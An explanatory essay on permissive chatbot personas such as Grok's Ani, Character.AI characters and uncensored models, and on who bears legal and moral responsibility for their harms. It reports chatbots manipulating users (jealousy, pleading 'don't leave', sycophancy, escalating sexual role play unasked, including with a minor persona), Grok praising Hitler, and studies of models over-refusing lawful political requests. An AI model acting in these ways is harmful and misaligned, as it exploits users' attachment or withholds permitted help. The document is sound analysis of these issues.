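# Permissive Chatbot Personas and Who Answers for the Harm They Cause

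## What permissive chatbot personas are and who is involved in making them

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. In its launch post that November, *Announcing Grok* (2023), the company promised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject, and advised people who hate humor not to use it. xAI explained that it wanted to build a tool useful to people of all political views and to empower users, "subject to the law".

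Mainstream chatbots refuse many requests, either by declining to answer or by declining to continue. They may refuse to write erotica, play a jealous lover, argue for a conspiracy theory or undress the person in a photograph. A permissive persona is a chatbot character or mode that somebody has deliberately set to refuse less than mainstream assistants do. This definition excludes chatbots that misbehave because of a bug and strict chatbots that a user has tricked, though companies and their critics often disagree about whether the cause was a deliberate setting, a bug or a user's trick.

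People disagree even more about who should be held responsible when a permissive chatbot hurts someone. Some think adults should be free to have these chatbots, while others think the makers owe their users protection. A third view, compatible with either of these, is that the person who misuses a chatbot is to blame.

### Where permissiveness is set

How permissive a chatbot is depends in large part on its training. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. The company that trains it, called the developer, then trains it further to behave as the company wants, and many refusals come from this later stage. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes the behavior it wants in a public document called the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior." Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI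 relaxed the document in February 2025 to allow written erotica in appropriate contexts.

Changing the models was harder than changing the document. When OpenAI later planned an erotic mode for ChatGPT, its engineers struggled to get explicit material reliably out of models built to avoid it. When they used training data with sexual content, the models also produced illegal scenarios, including incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives this account, drawing on reporting by the Financial Times.

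The system prompt is much quicker to change. It is a set of standing instructions, written by the company or a character's creator, that the model reads before the user's messages. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that rewriting it can alter a chatbot's behavior without a full update. xAI rewrote Grok's system prompt over the July 4 weekend of 2025. The new version included an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). On July 8 Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI temporarily took it offline.

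That one instruction was probably not the only cause. It also required that such claims have support, and the experts Czopek consulted thought Grok's training material, which included posts from X, probably contributed. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The New York Times tested Grok through that month's changes and found, according to The Decoder's summary, that by July 11 the updates had pushed answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. So a prompt can change a model's answers a lot, but training still limits the change.

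A character description is the same sort of text, written for a single character. On Character.AI, a service where people make and share characters, the creator must supply a name and a greeting and may add a tagline, a description and a longer definition. All of it goes into the language model. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected the texts behind 5.76 million of these characters for *Caught in a Mafia Romance*. They caution that such texts show how creators want a chatbot to behave, which may differ from how it does behave. Companies also write character descriptions. xAI wrote the instructions for Ani, an animated girlfriend in the Grok app whose "relationship" with a subscriber develops into sexually explicit behavior, according to MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*.

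Filters are programs separate from the model that block certain words or images on the way in or out, so a company can add one without retraining the model. They miss some of what they are meant to block. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that Character.AI screens new characters by keyword for slurs and profanity, but they still found one with the description "pedophile". They reported it, and it was still there several months later. In January 2026 xAI announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Testers for the child advocacy group Common Sense Media could still get revealing fakes from a free account fairly easily, according to the group's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026).

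An age gate limits who can reach a persona without changing the persona itself. Age assurance means any method of estimating or verifying a user's age, and some methods are very weak. *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* (Conger, 2025) reported that users of the Grok app reached its adult companions by entering a birth year. Grok's website did not check ages at all when Common Sense Media tested it.

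OpenAI estimates age from how a person uses ChatGPT. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), it announced separate rules for how ChatGPT should behave with users aged 13 to 17. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI began moving every user it detects as a minor to a version without romantic language or implied feelings. The Next Web put the age predictor's error rate at about 10 percent in internal tests. That figure doesn't show how often the system mistook children for adults, which is the more relevant error for an erotic product.

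An age gate that sorts users correctly can still fail if the model doesn't keep to its assigned persona. Grok offers users who say they are under 18 only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. When Common Sense Media's testers talked with it at length, it began replying in the voices of the adult companions and giving access to sexual role play.

### Three kinds of permissiveness

Some personas are permissive about information and opinion, meaning what the chatbot will tell a user or argue for. Grok's "conspiracy" mode and the July 2025 system prompt are examples. Common Sense Media found that Grok could present as plausible the claims that 9/11 was an inside job and that the moon landing was faked. This kind of permissiveness causes harm only when someone believes what the chatbot wrote or acts on it.

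Permissiveness about intimacy and role play concerns what a chatbot will pretend to be. It is most prominent in companion chatbots, which can sustain a social or intimate relationship with a user over many conversations. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines companions more broadly as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended, which makes ChatGPT a companion for some of its users.

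The relationship in Grok works partly like a game. Users earn points for long conversations and unlock more sexual content at higher levels, such as Ani in lingerie. Grok also sends push notifications inviting them back to continue a scene. The person at risk here is normally the user. Carlos, a married man, told Conger that when he said to Ani that he wanted no more intimate talk, the chatbot swore at him and expressed jealousy. This is one man's account, but it shows the kind of behavior at issue.

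A persona is permissive about third parties when it will produce output that depicts or targets a real person outside the conversation. In the best-known case, around the 2026 new year, users had Grok digitally undress real women and children in photographs. Those people had not chosen to take part, so the argument that adults may take their own risks does not apply to them.

Some cases fall near the border between categories. A chatbot that explains how to track an ex-partner's phone is permissive about information, since somebody still has to do the tracking, while one that writes threats addressed to the ex-partner by name is permissive about third parties.

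### A short product history

Replika, an app that lets each user shape a single companion, came out in 2017 and is among the oldest of these products. In 2023, it blocked new users from erotic conversations after Italian regulators questioned whether minors could access them. Replika told Conger that it had not designed or marketed its chatbots for erotic content and that it did not allow users under 18.

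Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Kieserman and colleagues report that it has more than 20 million active users and 18 million characters. They read 2,468 of the character texts and 2,078 posts from Reddit forums, and found a great deal of romantic role play in which a male character holds power over the user. Some users complained that the chatbots escalated sex and violence inappropriately, but many others complained that there was too little. The word "permissive" is an awkward fit for Character.AI because the company filters content and many of its users want less filtering. In late October 2025, the company announced that it would ban users under 18.

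Developers of open-weight models publish the files that make up the trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. In May 2023 Eric Hartford, a software engineer, released versions of such models that he had retrained to refuse far less, and defended the practice in an essay titled *Uncensored Models*. Others have since published many more models labelled "uncensored". A person who runs one at home faces no company filter or age check, and nobody can recall a copy once it has been downloaded.

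Grok's first companions, Ani and a foul-mouthed red panda called Bad Rudy, arrived in July 2025, and a male companion called Valentine followed. Desmarais (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok releases two new 'AI companions,' including an anime girlfriend*, pointed out that the app's store ratings were still "Teen" or 12+ at the time. Conger noted that xAI designed its own companions, while smaller rivals usually let users invent intimate characters and do not design explicit ones themselves.

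SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and went public in June, and xAI became SpaceXAI in July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). Older and newer documents use different names for the same business. Before the share sale, SpaceX had to list its risks for investors. It included Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode, which it described as "less reserved", according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. MLex (2026) reproduced a passage in which SpaceX named "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" among the dangers of "Spicy" mode. The passage shows that SpaceX had considered this risk by May 2026. It is not an admission that the harm occurred, and lawyers draft such lists broadly.

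In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI delayed the launch from December to early 2026, then put the plan on hold indefinitely in March 2026, as AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported. The company told the Financial Times that it first wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. Staff and investors had objected to the plan, and the company's advisers had warned of unhealthy attachments. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

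### The people involved

The developer trains the model, and the operator offers the chatbot to the public. The persona creator writes the character's description and behavior. A distributor, such as an app store, delivers the product or its output to people. One company may fill several of these roles, and some roles may be unfilled.

| Role | Ani, in the Grok app | A user's character on Character.AI | An "uncensored" open-weight model |
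|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | xAI | Character.AI's company | The original developer, plus whoever retrained the model |
| Operator | xAI | Character.AI's company | Perhaps nobody, if the user runs it at home |
| Persona creator | xAI | A user, often a stranger to the person chatting | Whoever writes the system prompt, often the user |
| Distributor | Apple's and Google's app stores | The same app stores | A model-sharing site such as Hugging Face |

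The other two people involved are the user, who types the messages, and the third-party victim, whom the output depicts or targets. X, which has belonged to xAI since 2025, also acts as a distributor of Grok's output, because the chatbot's reply can appear in public when someone tags it in a post there.

The company responsible for Ani is easy to identify. Responsibility for a user-made character is less clear, because the creator may be an anonymous teenager, while the company supplied the model, the filter and the audience. Kieserman and colleagues found no clear consensus among Character.AI users on whether the platform, the creators or the users should answer for unwanted output.

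### The legal basics

American lawsuits over chatbots rest mostly on legal ideas older than chatbots. One is negligence, for which the person suing must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, fell short of it and thereby caused an injury. An operator risks a negligence claim if it learns that one of its characters encourages self-harm and leaves it running for months.

Under strict product liability, someone injured when a faulty wire sets a toaster on fire does not have to prove that anyone at the factory was careless. A design defect is a flaw in how the maker planned the product, so every unit has it, and claimants often prove one by pointing to a feasible safer design. For example, an app might send sexual notifications to accounts with a stated age of 14 when a simple setting could have stopped them. Because courts often ask whether a safer design was reasonable, design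 defect claims can closely resemble negligence claims. A failure-to-warn claim concerns missing information, such as when a company knows that its teen mode weakens in long conversations and does not tell parents. These product liability claims usually require a "product", and lawyers dispute whether a chatbot's words are part of one.

Consumer protection statutes forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, as when a company advertises a chatbot as safe for children after its own tests have shown otherwise. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. An app that makes it nearly impossible to cancel and keeps charging could meet that test. A state attorney general or the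 Federal Trade Commission usually brings these cases, and often does not have to prove that the practice injured a particular person.

Companies have two main legal defenses. One is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for content that someone else supplied. If a user libels someone on a forum, the victim can sue the user but generally not the forum. The law fits chatbots poorly because the model composes its own sentences, drawing on the developer's training, a creator's description and a user's request. The protection weakens as a court attributes more of the output to the company.

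The First Amendment stops the government from punishing protected speech. It can also limit private lawsuits, since a court that awards damages is using state power. Courts would almost certainly strike down a ban on chatbots that criticize the governor. The amendment does not protect obscenity, true threats or sexual images of real children.

The stage a case has reached matters as much as its subject. A complaint contains allegations, and the defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case even if every alleged fact is true. Denying the motion only allows the claims to go forward, before anything has been proved. A federal judge in Florida largely denied such a motion in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A judge who grants the motion may be ruling only on the law, without deciding whether the alleged events happened.

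A preliminary injunction is a temporary order, such as one requiring a company to switch off an image tool until trial. To issue one, a judge predicts who will probably win and weighs the harm of waiting, but the final ruling can go the other way. A settlement ends a case by agreement, typically without an admission of fault or a court finding. Only a final judgment establishes liability. It may follow a trial or come earlier if the key facts are undisputed, and the losing side can usually appeal.

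## The case for less restricted chatbots

People who want chatbots to refuse less include executives who sell them, such as Musk and Altman, and free speech researchers without a commercial product. Many of the researchers work with The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. Their case is mainly moral, and a person can accept it without believing that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes.

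Proponents of less restricted chatbots all want some limits. When xAI launched Grok, it promised to work on safeguards against "catastrophic forms of malicious use". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* supports the freedom to "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions", but rules out detailed instructions for building a bomb or violating someone's privacy. Proponents disagree with their critics about lawful material that a cautious company would rather not produce.

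### Treating adults as adults

An adult can buy a novel about suicide or a book of erotica without telling the bookseller why. If a chatbot is another way to get lawful information and fiction, and nobody else gets hurt, an adult who asks it for such things should get them too.

Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, applied this principle to flirtation. ChatGPT would not flirt much by default, "but if an adult user asks for it, they should get it." In a harder example, he wrote that ChatGPT should not give suicide instructions by default but should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. Fortune reported that when the plan for erotica drew a backlash that October, he answered that "we are not the elected moral police of the world". He also had a business reason. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*,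 he had already conceded that tight rules made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users".

Altman's principle was to extend freedom "as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom", but this wording leaves unclear whether harm to the user counts. In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic statement of this outlook, John Stuart Mill allowed society to restrain an adult only to prevent harm to others. If harm to the user counts, Altman's principle offers much less to a lonely adult who wants an infatuated chatbot, because that adult is the person critics are worried about.

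The argument also implies that companies may offer less restricted chatbots, not that they must. OpenAI wronged nobody when it shelved its erotic mode, just as a bookseller wrongs nobody by not stocking erotica.

Unlike a bookseller, a chatbot company cannot see its customers, so it has to work out which of them are adults. Altman accepted that OpenAI would treat users as minors when in doubt and might sometimes ask for ID, which he called "a privacy compromise for adults" but thought worthwhile. An adult who wants an erotic conversation may therefore have to show ID to the company that holds the transcript. Yet in the same essay, Altman argued that conversations with AI deserve the kind of protection the law gives to talks with a doctor or lawyer.

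Even then some minors will get through. *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, an Engadget article citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's system at one point mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults. OpenAI could lower that share by treating more doubtful users as minors, but it would then send more adults to the ID check. The company's eight wellbeing advisers unanimously warned that minors would almost certainly find a way in.

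The harm from a failed age check depends heavily on the material behind it. A 15-year-old who slips past one and reads an argument for abolishing the monarchy is not harmed, but one who is drawn into a sexual role play that escalates over weeks may be. Acting on the adult-freedom argument therefore poses little risk to minors for most political and factual material, but a serious risk for erotica.

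### Questions that refusals block

A model that refuses by topic turns away everyone who raises the topic, including students writing essays. Most of these people have ordinary, lawful purposes, and on many topics the answer would do little damage no matter who received it. So the refusals do more harm than they prevent, and developers should cut them back. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes a further claim from the Model Spec, that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda."

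Researchers can measure how often models refuse lawful requests. In early 2024, The Future of Free Speech found that most chatbots refused more than 40 percent of its prompts and would often argue one side of a controversy but not the other, according to the extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*.

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI Models*, ran a larger test for the same think tank. Between August 26 and September 10, 2025, they sent 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight models. In 24 of the prompts they asked for the arguments behind a position, and in the other 40 they asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The topics included transgender athletes, the status of Taiwan and whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined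 or contradicted the request, but not if it did as asked and then added counterarguments.

| Model | Arguments accepted | Facebook posts accepted | All prompts accepted | Same company's model in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
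| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

All six American and French models would explain any of the positions. Some refused to write the post, which is a narrower restriction than critics of "censored" chatbots tend to describe. Only the two Chinese models refused requests for arguments, and every such refusal concerned a subject that is sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre.

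The small gaps in the table don't mean much. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 by four prompts, and the researchers sent each prompt only once, in English, with no conversation before it. They also chose contentious topics on purpose, so the table doesn't measure the share of everyday questions that chatbots refuse. It doesn't cover medical or sexual questions. The rise since 2024 is large enough to take seriously, and it complicates the case for permissive personas because Google roughly doubled its acceptance rate without selling an "unhinged" mode.

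Users may also run into problems other than outright refusal. Greene and Shapiro (2025), in *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, drew their questions from news headlines, which avoids hand-picked topics. They asked models to answer each question both yes and no, and to write social media posts taking each side. No model refused any request. But when asked for a post answering no, the GPT and DeepSeek models wrote one answering yes 22 percent of the time. When asked for a post answering yes, GPT wrote one answering no 11 percent of the time, and DeepSeek did so 13 percent of the time. GPT was especially unlikely to argue against free speech when asked.

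Some of these reversals may be mistakes, since a model can misread an instruction to argue the negative. But the rates varied a lot by issue, which looks more like a result of training than of misreading. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues counted a contradictory answer as a refusal, so the two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest.

### Who sets the limits

Hundreds of millions of people now look things up and draft their writing with models from a handful of companies. Those companies decide what the models will help a person say. They are unelected and disclose little about how they train their models. The argument is that they should therefore restrict lawful speech only when they have a strong reason and can state it.

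OpenAI has made a version of this argument about itself. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of society's good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025), Jordi Calvet-Bademunt argued from the user's side that heavy restriction harms "the diversity of perspective I can obtain", even when the answer is only for the person who asked. A speaker in a Big Think interview about the think tank's tests added that companies are building the same models into search, email and word processing, so the models' limits will apply there too.

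The best evidence for this worry comes from the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its decisions about users' posts. The board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested 10 models in March 2026 with requests about leaders and institutions in 10 places. In five of them, including Thailand, Saudi Arabia and China, the authorities enforce laws against criticizing those in power. The other five, including Chile and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The study collected 13,524 responses, all to English requests sent from Australia.

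The models refused 14 percent of requests for a protest flyer or a satirical poem about the permissive places and 34 percent about the restrictive ones. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticize the king of Thailand, saying that this would break Thai law, which does not bind a person in Australia. Other models cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders but then wrote the flyer about Donald Trump. The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable evidence of why a model refused.

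The pattern varied enormously between models:

- Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests.
- GPT-5.2 refused 23 percent for permissive places and 24 percent for restrictive ones.
- Llama 4 Maverick went from 0 to 30 percent.
- Claude Sonnet 4 went from 16 to 59 percent.

The pattern did not extend to everything the researchers asked. Models in both groups refused to give a yes-or-no opinion about a government 41 percent of the time, and they refused nearly all requests involving violence, wherever the target was. The Board could not determine the cause, which might be the training data or deliberate restrictions. It ran the tests with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off, so a finished app could well refuse more.

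These results support the complaint that private limits can spread one government's censorship to people in other countries. They give less support to the claim that a few companies control what anyone can say, because someone refused by one model can often get the flyer from another. Switching models is harder for someone using an app built on a single model, who may not know which model it is.

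A permissive chatbot is an odd remedy for concentrated power, because one company still controls its instructions. Grok accepted every prompt in the 2025 test, but the company rewrote its instructions over a holiday weekend that July and shifted its political answers. An acceptance rate measures how often a chatbot writes what users ask for, so it can't detect a slant in what the chatbot says unasked.

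In his essay *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford, the engineer who released less restricted open-weight models in 2023, objected that models trained on ChatGPT's output inherited the outlook of American popular culture and a liberal bias. He argued that Democrats and Republicans, Christians and Muslims should each be able to have their own model, and that the owner of a computer should decide what it does. This would give more people the power to set limits and to remove them, including limits that protect other people.

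Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues prefer to hold companies to a standard from international human rights law. Under that standard, a company should restrict speech only under a clear public rule, for a legitimate aim, and no more than that aim requires. Seven of the eight companies they studied had rules on hate speech, but none of the seven stated the aim. The eighth, xAI, had no such rules. The think tank is also suspicious of governments, and in July 2026 it objected to a Federal Trade Commission proposal on the "suppression of accuracy in AI systems".

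### The value of intimate and dark fiction

People have long enjoyed stories about captors, killers and cruel lovers, and few of us think readers of mafia romances should have to justify their taste. Role play with a chatbot offers some of the same pleasures and lets the user take part. If the people who choose it value it and the characters are imaginary, other people's distaste is a poor reason to forbid it. Hartford made this point about novelists, who need their villains to do terrible things, and about erotic role play, which he considered a legitimate use whether or not others approve.

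Kieserman and colleagues provide the best evidence of what users choose. Of the 1,468 most popular Character.AI characters they examined, 63 percent had texts that set up an intimate relationship with the user, 22 percent featured violence or abuse, and 18 percent featured obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment. Among 1,000 randomly chosen characters, the figures were 51, 12 and 9 percent, so abuse, violence and unhealthy attachment were about twice as common among the popular characters.

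On Reddit, some chatbot users said they wanted help with a story they were stuck on, or another adventure with a character from a favorite show. One wrote of finally experiencing "being loved or taken care of by a significant other". Another replayed situations that had once triggered mental health episodes, and considered this an important part of recovery. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common than complaints about too much. Users described filters that cut off a reply halfway or blocked a cuddle.

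This is good evidence of demand but much weaker evidence of benefit. The researchers read the character texts, not the conversations, and ranked popularity partly by the number of messages, which can be high for both contented and compulsive users. Of their 2,078 Reddit posts, 830 came from a forum or keyword searches about "addiction" to the service, so the posts can't show how common any experience is. Several people posted screenshots showing 19 hours or more a day on Character.AI. One user averaged almost seven hours and felt lonelier for it, while another was grateful to have got away from more harmful addictions.

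Companion chatbots also differ from novels in an important way, because a novel's text is fixed and a chatbot can steer the conversation as well as answer. One user complimented a character once and received a marriage proposal. Others found flirtation appearing in scenes between parents and children, and one posted a screenshot of sexual coercion with a warning for survivors. Respect for users' choices counts against the chatbot in these cases, because it led them away from the stories they had chosen.

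A defender of permissive fiction can accept this without giving up much. Altman said an adult should get flirtation by asking for it, which excludes a chatbot that starts it unasked. Kieserman and colleagues suggest letting users hide intimate characters, or labeling characters with tags and warnings as the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own does with stories. These labels would be less reliable than those on a finished story, because the model writes its half during the conversation and nobody can read it in advance. But the argument is harder to extend to Ani, whose makers reward longer conversations with more explicit ones.

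Many of these satisfied customers may have been children. Character.AI accepted users from age 13 when the researchers collected their data, a fifth of the popular characters had a school setting, and users wrote about skipping classes to chat. An argument based on adult freedom cannot use children's enjoyment as support. However, Kieserman and colleagues worry that heavy restriction may push users toward less regulated services. That seems plausible, though they did not measure how many would switch.

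### How far the arguments reach

Permissiveness about information and opinion gets the most support. The benefit is easy to identify, the 2025 and 2026 tests found that chatbots refused requests for lawful political speech, and most of the material needs no age check. Writing an argument on request is still different from presenting it as true. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues want users to be able to get a post claiming that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, but their position doesn't require Grok to tell people that the moon landing was faked. They think a chatbot asked whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory may reasonably give the most reliable information available.

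The arguments for less restricted chatbots work well for intimacy and role play when an adult asks for a particular kind of fiction and can stop after tiring of it. They get weaker as the product makes more of the choices, by escalating unprompted or sending notifications to bring the user back.

These arguments give little support for letting chatbots produce content that targets other people, except for satire. Free speech advocates rightly regard a satirical poem about a president as among the speech most worth protecting, even though it targets a real person. A fake nude of a classmate doesn't merit that protection. Altman's own principle doesn't extend to infringing on someone else's freedom, and OpenAI's commitment to intellectual freedom excludes violations of personal privacy. Even if the blame for the picture belongs to the user who asked for it, that is no reason to want a chatbot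 that will make it.

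## The case for protecting users from permissive design

The case for less restricted chatbots starts from what users want. Critics reply that companies help create those wants by designing chatbots that make people attached, and then profit from the attachment. In the critics' view, a company that designs such a product should prevent foreseeable harm and pay for any it fails to prevent.

The best-known people making this case are parents whose children died. Tech Justice Law, a public-interest legal group, brings lawsuits for some of them, and the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, advises lawyers on how the chatbots work. Both groups therefore have a stake in the outcome. Several legal scholars have reached similar conclusions using arguments from economics, consumer law and family law.

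### Permissiveness as a business decision

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots. Garcia, a lawyer, sued the company that fall and testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. In her written statement, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she described a chatbot that played Sewell's romantic partner, claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist and never told him to talk to a human when he confided suicidal thoughts.

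In her testimony, she blamed the design of Character.AI's chatbots, saying the company gave them humanlike mannerisms, constant validation and a detailed memory to keep children talking for as long as possible. She also said that AI companies and their investors had understood for years that capturing children's emotional dependence "means market dominance". As evidence, she quoted podcast interviews in which Noam Shazeer, one of the founders, said he wanted to "launch as fast as we can" and "let people use it however they want".

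These are one party's claims, and her lawsuit settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Shazeer's remarks suggest he was in a hurry and didn't much mind what people used the product for, but they don't show that anyone set out to make children dependent.

New Mexico's attorney general obtained internal Meta documents for a lawsuit against the company. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted its chatbots to be "less restrictive than proposed" and wanted to frame the matter around "general principles of choice and non-censorship", according to a summary of a February 2024 meeting cited in DZRH's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but managers had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision, as Engadget's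 *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reported. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking and said the same documents show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users.

If the summary is accurate, an executive deliberately chose permissiveness. The summary doesn't establish why, since a sincere belief in free choice and a wish for growth could lead to the same instruction. Other leaked Meta documents are clearer about motive. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an argument for new legislation by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that they describe training chatbots to start conversations unprompted to bring users back and retain them.

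The argument applies even to companies with good motives. Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, points out that a company that voluntarily makes its companion chatbot less addictive will lose users to competitors that don't. A conscientious company might therefore keep features it dislikes. Her remedy is a minimum standard for every company, so that none loses business by being careful.

Critics also argue that companies could build safer versions if they had to. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) called the August 2026 launch of ChatGPT's teen version an admission that OpenAI knew its chatbot was harmful and could switch the harmful features off. The launch shows that OpenAI can switch features off, but not that it knew they were harmful to adults, since a company may reasonably think that romantic talk suits a 40-year-old and not a 14-year-old.

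### What the company knows and the user doesn't

An operator can study millions of conversations and test a persona before release, while a user sees only their own conversations. The operator may therefore learn that a safeguard fails in long conversations well before any customer could. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026), a philosophical paper, adds that companion providers know their design will make people rely on the product, and that the providers benefit from this reliance.

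In July 2026 Tech Justice Law helped bring a lawsuit for a man who had survived a suicide attempt, alleging that OpenAI ignored its own internal research, according to the group's page *Ensuring AI Safety*.

 That remains an allegation.

Even after a death, families can find it hard to learn what happened. Garcia testified that Character.AI had claimed her son's final messages as confidential "trade secrets", so her lawyers had been able to read them but she had not.

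The remedy has to do more than punish companies for ignoring harms they know about, because that alone would reward them for not looking for harms. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. The group wants Congress to require them to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, evaluate their products and publish the results. *A Liability Framework for AI Companions* (Gordon-Tapiero, 2025) argues that a company that knows its companion harms vulnerable users should at least warn them.

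### Whether an attached user is choosing freely

Warnings help only if people can act on them, and Bernstein describes two design techniques that make that harder. Companies make a companion seem human by giving it a voice, a memory, a backstory and apparent needs. She quotes one chatbot's reply to a user who was trying to leave: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Companies also rely on sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement, which leads users to trust the chatbot more. She argues that adolescents are especially susceptible because the parts of the brain that respond to social reward develop earlier than those that control impulses.

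Knowing that a chatbot is software may not prevent attachment. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk privately with ELIZA, his simple conversation program, though she knew what it was. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) retells this story and argues that what is new is an industry that profits from such attachments, which Figueroa calls "affection as a service". *The Six Harms Doctrine* (Mobley) argues that because users can grow attached even when they know they are talking to software, the legal defense that a user accepted the risk is substantially weaker.

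*Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* argues by analogy that explaining a product in the terms of service does not settle a company's obligations to its users. It compares the company to a firm that scripts every step by which its advisers build intimacy with clients. Even if the contract disclosed the scripting, the firm would still foster deep reliance while keeping the power to reassign the adviser or end the service. Huntington notes in *AI Companions and Family Law* that family law already intervenes in harmful relationships to correct an imbalance of power, and she sees a similar imbalance between technology companies and their users.

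These arguments show that attachment can weaken consent, but not that it removes it. People also stay too long with human partners who flatter them, and the law rarely protects adults from unwise romances. The arguments are most persuasive about children and about particular techniques, such as pleading with someone who is trying to log off. They are weak when an adult asks for a flirtatious character, enjoys the conversation and then closes the app.

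### The cheapest way to prevent harm

Many legal scholars argue that the law should put the cost of a harm on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Suppose a companion app sends sexual messages to teenagers' accounts, and an engineer could stop it with a week's work. Otherwise, thousands of parents would each have to discover the messages, learn the controls and keep checking. The company has little financial reason to do that week's work if it never pays for the harm, but having to pay would make prevention the cheaper option.

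American product liability law rests partly on this reasoning. Lawfare explains that the prospect of paying damages should lead manufacturers to test their products and add safety precautions before selling them, as long as each precaution costs less than the harm it prevents.

Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, adds that the party who pays for harm must also be one who responds to the incentive to prevent it. He calls the AI company the "cheapest deterrable cost avoider" for physical injuries. He argues that consumers respond poorly because they misjudge risks and their health insurers don't charge them more for using risky AI products. He would make companies pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of their AI systems, even if they weren't careless, under a federal scheme modeled on workers' compensation.

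Logue's scheme does not extend easily to companion chatbots. His examples are self-driving cars, medical AI and robots, and he rejects no-fault liability for financial advice because companies can't insure against a market crash. Insurers might be able to price the risk of physical injury linked to a chatbot, but loneliness or a damaged marriage would be much harder to trace to a product. The scheme would also replace state injury lawsuits for the harms it covered, whereas Garcia asked Congress to protect state product liability law.

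Sometimes a user can prevent harm more easily than the company can. A user who wants a fake nude of a classmate can choose not to ask for it. But the company can block thousands of such requests with one change, so both may deserve some responsibility.

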